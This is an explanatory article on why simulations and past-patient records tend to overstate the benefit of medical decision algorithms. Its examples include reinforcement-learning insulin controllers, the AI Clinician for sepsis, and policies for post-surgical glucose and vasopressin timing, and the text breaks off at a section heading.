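Many medical algorithms only advise a doctor or nurse. Their advice can change what happens to a patient only if it differs from what the clinician would have done anyway and the clinician follows it. If clinicians follow advice at random, the benefit is:

benefit per patient = d × u × g

Here d is the share of patients for whom the advice differs from the clinician's own plan, u is the share of that advice clinicians follow, and g is the average gain from following it. Simulations and scores from past records usually set u to 1, meaning that clinicians follow all of that advice.

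Suppose the advice differs for 300 of 1,000 patients. For 200 of them it is good, and following it prevents a complication in one in five. For the other 100 it is bad, and following it causes a complication in one in ten. If clinicians follow all the advice, they prevent 40 complications and cause 10, so 30 fewer patients have a complication. The table shows what happens if they follow only half.

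| Advice that clinicians follow | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Fewer complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Half, at random | 100 | 50 | 15 |
| Half, mostly the good | 140 | 10 | 27 |
| Half, mostly the bad | 60 | 90 | 3 |

An algorithm's benefit depends on how often users follow its advice and on whether they can tell good advice from bad. If the benefit is halved, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

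Half of the public might plausibly follow an algorithm's advice. In a survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. The survey relied on the memories of a small group of online workers, and doctors may behave quite differently.

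*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested how well doctors tell good advice from bad. Forty-six physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with help from a language model. On some questions, the model's answer or its cited sources were wrong, which the study invitation didn't mention. The advice made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of the wrong answers. Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse in both cases than the AI alone. A simulated trial that assumed the radiologists accepted every recommendation would have given them the AI's higher score.

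## Why does an algorithm chosen in a simulator look better than it is?

Part of the gap between simulated and clinical benefit can arise before any patient takes part, when developers choose which algorithm to report. Simulations are easy to run, so developers often try many versions and keep the one with the best score. That score tends to be too high, because a version can rank first either by being good or by happening to suit the virtual patients, meals and sensor errors in the test.

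In an invented example, a team compares 20 controllers that would each keep glucose in range 70% of the time across every virtual patient the simulator could produce. The team tests them on a small sample, so each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores is 73.7% on average. A controller picked for having the highest score therefore looks 3.7 points better than it is on average, or nearly an hour a day, even though each test was unbiased.

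The table shows how much the winner's score overstates its true time in range, in percentage points.

| Equally good controllers compared | Error of 2 points | Error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that the controllers' errors are independent. If every controller runs on the same virtual patients, they share some of the error, so picking the best one overstates its performance by less. The comparator is usually a single version, not the best of several, so the simulated benefit includes the winner's full overstatement.

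Choosing by score still helps when some controllers are better than others. If their true times in range also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the 20 scores is about 5.3 points above the group's average. About half of that lead is real, and the rest is luck.

### Why the error points upwards

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate simulation optimisation bias. They study robots, and their simulated worlds differ in quantities such as friction and mass. For insulin, a world would be one virtual patient. If J(θ) is the average score of policy θ over all possible worlds, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average score over a random sample of n worlds, then:

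E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] ≥ max J(θ)

Each maximum is over all the policies the developer could choose, and E means the average over repeated samples. The left side is the best score a developer finds, on average, and the right side is the true score of the best policy.

Let θ* be the policy with the highest true score. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. Over many samples, the average score of θ* equals its true score, so the average highest score is at least that large. The policy that the developer picks can't truly be better than θ*, so on average its score is too high by at least the gap between the average highest score and the true score of θ*.

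A smaller invented example shows how the bias shrinks as a developer tests on more virtual patients. Controller A keeps insulin-sensitive patients in range 80% of the time and resistant patients 70%. Controller B does the reverse. Both kinds of patient are equally common, so each controller's true average is 75%. A developer who tests on one virtual patient will always find a controller that scores 80%. With two patients drawn at random, the winner scores 77.5% on average, with ten 76.2%, and with a hundred 75.4%. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the average bias never grows as the developer adds simulated worlds.

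### When the equations are wrong

The proof assumes that reality is one of the worlds the simulator can produce. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine, and they know of no way to estimate how well a policy will transfer to a world outside that range. For insulin dosing, the assumption fails if the simulator's equations leave out exercise or illness.

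Adding virtual patients doesn't fix errors caused by the simulator itself. Suppose the 20 controllers' 2-point errors come from missing exercise equations instead of a small sample. The winner again looks 3.7 points too good, but it will still score 73.7% on a thousand new virtual patients, because none of them exercise either.

Searching among many controllers in a simulator favours those that its errors make look better than they are. Without that search, wrong equations could just as well make every controller look worse. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe an early hypothesis that the best solutions found in simulation often depend on whatever it simulates poorly. They also cite software agents that learned to exploit flaws in a physics engine. The insulin controller that Beolet and colleagues criticised for waiting while glucose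 stayed high may be a medical example. Beolet and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on a simulator as explicitly aiming to overfit it.

### A controller for twenty virtual people

In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhu, Li and colleagues trained a controller on the UVA/Padova simulator. Every five minutes, the controller stops the background insulin or sets it to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the usual rate. A second version can also give glucagon. An ordinary dose calculator calculates the insulin for meals.

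The controller first learned from 1,500 simulated days of an average virtual adult or adolescent. It then spent 30 days adjusting to each of ten adults and ten adolescents. The team tested it on the same 20 virtual people for 90 days, comparing it with low-glucose suspend, a pump feature that stops insulin when glucose is low.

| | Low-glucose suspend | New controller, insulin alone | New controller, insulin and glucagon |
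|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: time in range | 77.6% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| Adults: time below range | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Adolescents: time in range | 55.5% | 65.9% | 78.8% |
| Adolescents: time below range | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

With insulin alone, time in range rises by about 50 minutes a day for adults and two and a half hours for adolescents. The abstract reports a significant fall in low glucose in every scenario, but the detailed results don't mark the fall as significant for adolescents with insulin alone.

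The simulation was more demanding than many. Meals varied in size and timing, virtual people's carbohydrate estimates ranged from 30% too low to 10% too high, and insulin sensitivity varied by 20% or 30%. The product would also adjust to a person and then treat that same person in real use, as it did in the simulation. Reusing virtual people matters more for the design decisions than for this adjustment, because the researchers kept no separate group to test those decisions on.

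Zhu and colleagues tried four formulas for the reward, the number that the controller learns to maximise. All four gave the most credit for glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL but penalised highs and lows differently. On the simulator, the formulas produced times in range of 75%, 88%, 86% and 93%, and the team used the last one. They also chose the type of neural network by simulated time in range.

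Results from the four formulas span 18 points, more than five times the adults' 3.4-point gain over the comparator. A spread that large probably isn't luck, and it shows how strongly the result depends on tuning to this simulator. Nobody knows whether the same formula would perform best in people. None of the formulas included what patients care about beyond glucose.

The 93% came from the version with glucagon, which then scored 85.6% in the ten adults. The selection effect may explain part of that fall, but the ten adults may also have been harder to treat than the adult used for tuning. Without a separate group of virtual people, we can't tell how much each contributed.

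Zhu and colleagues say that clinical validation is still necessary, and name the simulator's main limitation as "over-estimating the efficacy of glycemic interventions".

### An easy opponent

Low-glucose suspend can only withhold insulin, whereas a closed loop also adds it when glucose is high. Much of the adolescents' gain came from less time above range, which fell from 37.6% to 28.6% with insulin alone, and an existing closed loop would probably have achieved some of that reduction. Two closed-loop systems were already on the market, but Zhu and colleagues made no head-to-head comparison because other teams' controllers and test conditions are hard to reproduce.

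In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) show how much the comparator matters. They tested several treatments on the same 30 virtual patients, for 3,000 days per patient per treatment. The conventional controller reacts to the glucose level and its changes, and the team tuned it separately for each patient. All figures are medians.

| Treatment | User enters meals? | Time in range | Time below range |
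|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed background insulin and meal doses | Yes | 71.1% | 2.6% |
| Conventional controller | No | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Learned controller | No | 72.7% | 0.7% |
| Conventional controller and meal doses | Yes | 76.5% | 3.2% |
| Learned controller and meal doses | Yes | 77.1% | 0.0% |

The learned controller with meal doses increases time in range by 6.0 percentage points over fixed insulin, or almost an hour and a half a day. It gains only 0.6 points, or about eight minutes a day, over the conventional controller with the same meal doses. It reduces low glucose by a similar amount compared with either one. That reduction may be smaller in people, because the virtual patients in this study never ate anything to treat a low.

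A comparator can also be weak because nobody tuned it. If a team spends weeks tuning its own controller and runs the comparator on default settings, only the team's controller benefits from selection. Fox and colleagues avoided this by tuning the conventional controller for the same risk score that the learned controller minimised.

Even a tuned comparator can score very differently in another study. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) also used 30 virtual patients and a conventional controller with meal doses, tuned for each patient. That controller's average time in range was 61.6%, about 15 points below the median in the table. The learned controller reached 65.3%, better than its comparator but still 11 points below the conventional controller of Fox and colleagues. Differences in meals, glucose targets and scoring could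 explain this. The benefit in each study is therefore meaningful only relative to that study's own comparator.

### Sending only the winners to trial

Selection continues after publication, because a company is more likely to pay for a trial of an algorithm that did well in simulation. This alone would make the average benefit smaller in trials than in simulation, even if the simulator were right on average.

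Suppose that, across many candidate algorithms, the true benefit averages 2 points of time in range with a standard deviation of 2, and that simulation adds an unbiased error with the same standard deviation. If companies run trials only for algorithms with a simulated benefit above 5 points, about one in seven will qualify. Those algorithms will have an average benefit of 6.5 points in simulation but a true average of 4.2. Even if nobody made a mistake, the trials would show about a third less benefit than the simulations.

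A trial planned around the 6.5 points would be too small, because detecting 4.2 points with the same reliability takes about 2.3 times as many people. A developer can simulate the chosen algorithm again on new virtual patients and plan the trial around the second result, but this removes only the error that comes from sampling.

### Testing on new virtual patients

The simplest remedy is to hold back some virtual patients for testing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) divides the 30 common virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for choosing between versions and 6 for the final test. Each set has equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. Choosing between versions therefore doesn't inflate the final score, but that score rests on only two virtual patients per age group.

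Other studies reuse virtual patients from earlier experiments in their final evaluation. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* reports exploratory experiments on one virtual adolescent, who was also among the 30 in the final evaluation.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how far scores fall on new virtual patients. They tested eight algorithms designed to limit harm during training as well as maximise the reward. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained each algorithm on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others.

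On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms achieved 83% to 89% time in range and met the study's safety targets, a time in range above 80% and a glucose risk index below 5. On the new patients, the seven achieved 74% to 78%, a drop of 8 to 13 points each, and none met either target. The eighth stayed below 40% in both groups.

Reporting only the scores on training patients would have overstated time in range by about two and a half hours a day. Most of this gap probably comes from fitting a single patient's responses too closely, which is a more severe problem than picking a version that scored well by luck. Some may come from the length of the test, because training used one-day runs and testing used seven-day runs. The training scores in this study still ranked the seven algorithms well. Their order was almost the same on the new patients, with only two adjacent pairs swapping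 places.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield, a program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. It forecasts glucose under the doses the algorithm is most likely to choose and lowers the probability of the risky ones. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. In virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six algorithms and slightly lowered it for the other two. But its forecaster learned from the same simulator, so an error in the simulator's equations could cause both the algorithm and the shield to make mistakes. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may make the forecasts invalid.

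Detecting rare harms takes far more testing than measuring average benefits. One of Fox and colleagues' controllers let glucose fall below 5 mg/dL in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs. None of these failures occurred in the first 450 runs, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time. At a rate of 20 in 9,000, a set of 450 runs would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

Training by trial and error is also unstable, so a controller can get worse as it learns. Fox and colleagues saved a copy after each of 300 training rounds. When they tested the last copy, almost half of the runs ended in a dangerous failure. Choosing the copy with the lowest risk on separate simulated days lowered the failure rate to nearly a fifth, and first discarding copies that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL lowered it to 0.07%. Their final test used new simulated days, so it scored the chosen copy fairly,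 but only for the same virtual patients.

Emerson, Guy and McConville argue that a controller that keeps learning while a patient uses it can't go back to its best copy, so they tested the last copy of a similar controller. Its time in range was 34.9%, and 13.3% of runs ended in failure. Choosing the best copy is good practice for a controller that will stay fixed, but the result doesn't show how well one that keeps changing will perform.

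### Varying the patient and changing the simulator

Developers can also vary the simulator's parameters during training, so that the policy has to work under many slightly different simulated conditions. Roboticists call this domain randomisation, and their evidence for it comes from tests on real machines.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters trained policies to keep a ball at the centre of a tilting plate and to balance a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained with one fixed set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Policies trained with varied parameters worked in most cases, without any training on the real machines.

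The team also used their bias measure to decide when to stop training. They compared each candidate policy with reference policies trained on other random worlds. If a reference policy did much better than the candidate on the worlds used to train that reference, the candidate still depended too much on its own sample, and the team trained again with more worlds.

The pole was harder for every policy. The researchers suspect this was because the simulator left out an effect, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Varying the parameters protects against wrong values, but much less against effects that the equations leave out. Equations for a person leave out many more effects than equations for a cart, so the success in robots is only modest evidence that varying the parameters will work for insulin dosing.

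Too little variation has no effect, and with too much the policy fails to learn, according to the 2021 review of this method. A single insulin controller that has to be safe for very sensitive people may give everyone else too little. Most methods vary each parameter independently, also according to the review. Applied to virtual patients, this could create bodies that couldn't exist, which the UVA/Padova builders took care to discard.

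A second simulator, like the one in the flexible insulin therapy study, can reveal errors in the first simulator's equations. The review reports notable differences when researchers moved a robot policy from one physics engine to another, even for solid objects whose physics is well understood.

Another check, used in robotics, is to run several policies in simulation and in reality, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. According to Muratore and colleagues, a correlation near 1 predicts good transfer to reality, while one near 0 suggests that the policies have exploited the simulator. Medicine rarely has the data for this check, because it requires trials of several algorithms, including some that did badly in simulation.

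### Learning from recorded days

A controller can also learn from records of past treatment, without trial and error, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In a study by Emerson, Guy and McConville, the method that did best overall penalises doses that differ from those in the records, which keeps the controller close to treatment already tried. It improved time in range by 3.7 percentage points, or 53 minutes a day, without increasing low glucose.

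They left the learning algorithms' settings at their published values, because tuning them would have meant trying out versions on the patient. That also left less room for selection, although they did compare three algorithms and take the best one forward. The new controller needed about 100 days of records per person to beat the conventional one. Its time in range fell by 13 points when it learned from records of a poorly tuned controller instead of the best one.

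However, the records in this study came from the simulator, so they contained its errors. Records from real patients, which Beolet and colleagues used, would avoid those errors, but developers would still need a way to score the new policy.

Researchers still test most of the newer, more sophisticated controllers on virtual patients. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users mark the parts of their glucose records they like, then trains a controller to produce more of them. In a test on three virtual patients, with a formula supplying the preferences, it lowered a glucose risk score by 15% compared with a conventional controller of the kind used in commercial devices. The researchers call reinforcement-learning glucose controllers unsuitable for real-world use despite their strong simulated results, although a few learned dosing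 systems have reached trials in people.

*Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Kondrup and colleagues, 2026) tested a glucose forecaster on real patients' records, but tested its dosing policies only on virtual patients. The forecaster, which was trained on virtual patients, predicted the correct glucose range 91.31% of the time in the real records. But it forecasts one short step at a time, and glucose seldom changes range within a few minutes, so repeating the last reading would probably score well too.

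Reported gains are often small. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* reports 72.51% time in range for virtual adults, an increase of 2.54% over its baseline. That is less than the 3.7 points that luck alone produced in the example of 20 equal controllers. The gain may still be real, since the error in this study may be smaller than in the example, but to judge it a reader would need to know how many versions the team tried and which virtual patients it tested them on.

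*DiabAgent* describes a plan to improve the simulator by rebuilding it for each person from that person's sensor and device records, including sensor errors and patterns of events. Some of the records would be held back to check the result before the agent advises that person.

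## Can records of past patients stand in for a trial?

Off-policy evaluation, which scores a new policy on past patients' records, avoids a simulator's errors. Because each record shows the result of only one course of treatment, the method relies on patients whose doctors happened to choose what the new policy recommends.

### Reweighting past patients

The basic method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight. The weight is large if the new policy was much more likely than the doctors to make the choices in that patient's record, and zero if the new policy would never have made one of them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the calculation:

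w = product over all decisions t of [ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_doctors(a_t | s_t) ]

estimated value = (1/N) · Σ w·R

Here s_t is the patient's recorded condition at decision t, and a_t is the treatment given. Each π is the probability of choosing that treatment in that condition. R is the outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death, and N is the number of patients. The estimate is right on average if there are enough records and a complete account of what the doctors' choices depended on.

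Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors chose that treatment half the time at each of 10 decisions. Each record has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the policy at every decision, so about 5 of 5,000 records match. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and the other 4,995 get a weight of zero. If 5 patients match and 4 of them survived, the estimated survival rate is 4 × 1,024 / 5,000, or 82%. If only 3 had survived, it would be 61%. If 8 patients matched and 7 survived, the estimate would be 143%.

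Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the last case it gives 7 out of 8, or 88%. The method adds a little bias in small samples, and the estimate still depends on eight people.

If the doctors had agreed with the policy 90% of the time instead of 50%, about 1,740 of the 5,000 records would match. The method therefore works best for policies that differ little from what doctors already do.

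The doctors' probabilities don't appear in the records, so researchers have to estimate them too. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, says the quality of the result depends critically on this step. If doctors chose a treatment 50% of the time and the researchers' model puts it at 45%, the error compounds over 10 decisions and makes each weight almost three times too large.

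### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of the method is in sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that chooses both doses every four hours.

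The team trained a treatment policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one Boston hospital. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 possible patient states and divided each of the two treatments into five dose levels, which gives 25 combinations. The policy earned 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not. The team built 500 versions, kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on estimated performance in held-back Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals.

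Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given less fluid on average and kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the policy's recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system would need testing in clinical trials.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut sepsis deaths from around 13% to 5%. That would be extraordinary, given that Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to find new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had uniformly failed.

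### Twenty-five usable patients

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team, had circulated a warning about such estimates earlier the same year. They trained a similar policy on sepsis patients from the same Boston database and held back 3,855 patients to evaluate it. On average, only 25 of these had received the recommended treatment throughout, and their stays lasted about 15 hours, compared with an average of 52. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

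With so few matches, the unweighted estimators gave scores many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One of the weighted estimators gave believable scores, but its highest-scoring policy was to never give fluids or vasopressors.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are mildly ill, and 5% of them die with or without treatment. The other 500 are severely ill, and 40% die with treatment and 80% without. Doctors treat every severely ill patient and half of the mildly ill ones, and 22.5% of all patients die. Only mildly ill patients go untreated, so 5% of untreated patients die. Judging by their records, never treating anyone appears to prevent more than three-quarters of the deaths, but it would actually raise mortality to 42.5%. Recording how ill each patient is wouldn't correct this estimate, because no severely ill patient goes untreated.

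This can mislead learning algorithms as well as evaluation methods. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Aggressive treatment had a poor record in that group, and clinicians had tried almost nothing else. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy with the same tendency. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another sepsis study, does not use off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would score so well.

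The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose their policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses matched. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the distance from the recommendation mostly reflected how ill the patient was.

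The policies were also unstable. When the researchers regrouped the patients into 100 conditions from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 conditions, agreement fell to 14%.

### What doctors saw and nobody wrote down

More records would help with the shortage of matches, but not with confounding, which occurs when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Researchers can adjust for that factor if it is in the records, but often it isn't.

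In another invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but half look worse to doctors at the bedside. A drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups, and doctors give it mainly to the patients who look worse.

| | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked worse | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Looked better | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
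| Everyone | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

Researchers who have only the records see the bottom row, where a drug that saves lives appears to raise mortality by 8 percentage points. Records from a million patients would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

In the published version of the cardiovascular modelling study (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), the policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last 10 hours. Families sometimes decide with the doctors to stop intensive treatment, but the data didn't include those decisions, so it looks as if doctors withheld a drug and the patient then died.

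### Replies and better estimators

Jeter (2019) challenged the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied with more detail on their methods in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They described the system as showing how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations "towards optimal treatment decisions", a more modest claim than the original paper's title.

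The AI Clinician's large test set is a strength. If records matched at the rate Gottesman and colleagues found, its 79,073 admissions would leave about 500 usable ones instead of 25. The policy was also developed on data from one set of hospitals and given its final score on data from another, so choosing it from 500 versions did not inflate that score. Neither the larger test set nor the separate hospitals solve the problem of unrecorded reasons.

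Gottesman and colleagues still recommend using the records, but for policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". A policy can also suggest several acceptable treatments instead of one, so that many more records count toward the estimate and the doctor makes the final choice. Researchers should always report how many patients the estimate actually depends on.

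Doubly robust estimators make better use of the few matching records. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the formula, which for a single decision amounts to:

estimate = predicted outcome under the new policy + w · (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

A model predicts how each patient would do, and the weighted records only correct its errors. If the model gave a patient an 80% chance of survival and the patient survived, the weight multiplies 0.2 instead of 1, so a single record affects the estimate less. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are right.

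If neither is right, the model's errors get into the result. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the model alone scored the learned policy at about 70, although a policy with no deaths would have scored about 50 for stays of average length. The weighted doubly robust estimator kept some of this overestimate and ranked the learned policy above the doctors. With an estimator that used no model, the learned policy no longer came out ahead.

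Other methods estimate how much hidden factors could matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to estimate the worst result a policy might have if patients' responses differed from those in the records by up to a chosen multiple. On a simple sepsis simulator, the main estimator valued a policy at 0.53 with no difference allowed, 0.52 with up to a twofold difference and 0.34 with up to a fourfold difference. A reader can then judge whether hidden factors that strong are plausible.

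Researchers need a simulator to test such methods because they can know the right answer only there. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulated sepsis patients with 2,880 possible conditions but let the estimators distinguish only 1,440 of them. The policy under evaluation had a true value of −2.3, worse than the −1.8 of the policy that produced the records, so an estimator that ranked it higher would have been wrong.

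All these remedies still rest on assumptions about what the records leave out. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls the assumption that nothing important is missing "rarely true" and advises treating most results as hypotheses.

### Insulin after heart surgery

Glucose gives researchers more data than survival does because it yields a result every hour. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called GLUCOSE to set hourly insulin doses on the first day after an operation. They trained it on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 from the same hospital and 649 from other hospitals.

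| Estimated reward | Clinicians | GLUCOSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | −1.29 | 0.0 | 1.29 |
| Other hospitals | −1.02 | −0.63 | 0.39 |

An hour between 140 and 180 mg/dL earns 0.2 points, and an hour below 70 or above 220 loses a full point. The calculation discounts later hours so steeply that only about the next three matter, so a perfect day would score about 0.6 and the worst possible day about −3.

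The benefit was 70% smaller in other hospitals. The team had trained 200 models and kept the one that scored best on the internal test patients, so its internal score was partly due to chance. The other hospitals also had different patients and practices, and their records were often incomplete. The team excluded 4,838 patients because the doses of insulin or other drugs were unclear.

Clinicians' doses exactly matched GLUCOSE's in 27% of cases at the first hospital and 20% elsewhere. Over 24 hourly decisions, almost no record would match throughout, so importance sampling would have been useless. Desman and colleagues instead used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total future reward from a patient's condition and the current dose. The value of a dose is the reward for that hour plus the model's prediction of the total reward from the next hour on, assuming GLUCOSE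 chooses all later doses. This method uses every recorded hour, but the model has to extrapolate for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

The choice of reward also affects the comparison. The reward deducts 0.31 points an hour for a steady glucose of 110 mg/dL, about as much as for 197, although the study defines appropriate control as 70 to 180. GLUCOSE recommended less insulin than clinicians gave whenever glucose was below 180. The largest disagreements were at about 140 mg/dL, where clinicians at the first hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Some of the estimated benefit may therefore arise only because clinicians were aiming for a lower glucose than the level the reward scores highest.

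Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to choose doses for 20 of the patients, using the whole record, including how glucose had responded. GLUCOSE's doses were closer to the endocrinologists' choices than the treating clinicians' doses were. At the first hospital, the average difference was 0.9 units an hour for GLUCOSE and 1.97 for the clinicians. Elsewhere, it was 1.90 and 2.24. This is reassuring about safety, but agreement with experts doesn't show what would have happened to the patients had they received GLUCOSE's doses.

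### When to start vasopressin

When sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure (septic shock), doctors usually start with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

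Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of these patients, while the policy would have given it to 87% and started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. About 41% of the patients died. If the association were entirely causal, following the policy would lower that to roughly 35%.

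The team tested this result more thoroughly than most. They checked whether agreement with the policy was associated with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, which agreement couldn't affect. The association wasn't significant (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable bias.

They also calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and survival by a factor of about 1.46. Associations that strong would not be unusual in intensive care. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors had dealt with it, and both could plausibly matter that much.

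The result also depended on modelling choices. When the policy gave slightly less weight to later rewards, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when the time blocks were two hours instead of one, or when the parts of the reward had equal weights.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, quotes a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Among patients with a 41% risk of death, that would mean about 39% die, compared with the 35% estimated under the policy. The trials didn't test the policy's timing, and some of their subgroup results suggest that patients who start vasopressin earlier benefit more, so the policy could be right. But its estimated benefit is about three times what the trials suggest,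 and confounding is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

Missing measurements also weaken such studies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, estimated that their policy would lower hospital mortality in two databases. In the larger one, 66% of patients had missing data. For the typical patient among them, the researchers had filled in 87% of the values, usually by copying the previous measurement.

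### Tests on patients since then

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of the AI Clinician, GLUCOSE or the vasopressin policy. Research on the AI Clinician has mostly looked at its safety and its effect on doctors. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) checked the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented doctors with the AI Clinician's suggested doses in 24 written cases. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians received safe and unsafe advice about sepsis in a mock intensive-care unit.

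Desman and colleagues propose running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care, then testing it in a trial. They modelled their expert evaluation on that of an earlier insulin-dosing system for type 2 diabetes, one of the few systems learned from records that researchers have since tried on patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomised trials, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to use their model in real clinical settings.

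A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is comparing earlier and later starts of vasopressin. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals switch between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and when it is high (0.4). The result could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the policy picks the right hour for each patient. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, still describes the best time to start as uncertain.

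### Prediction is easier to check

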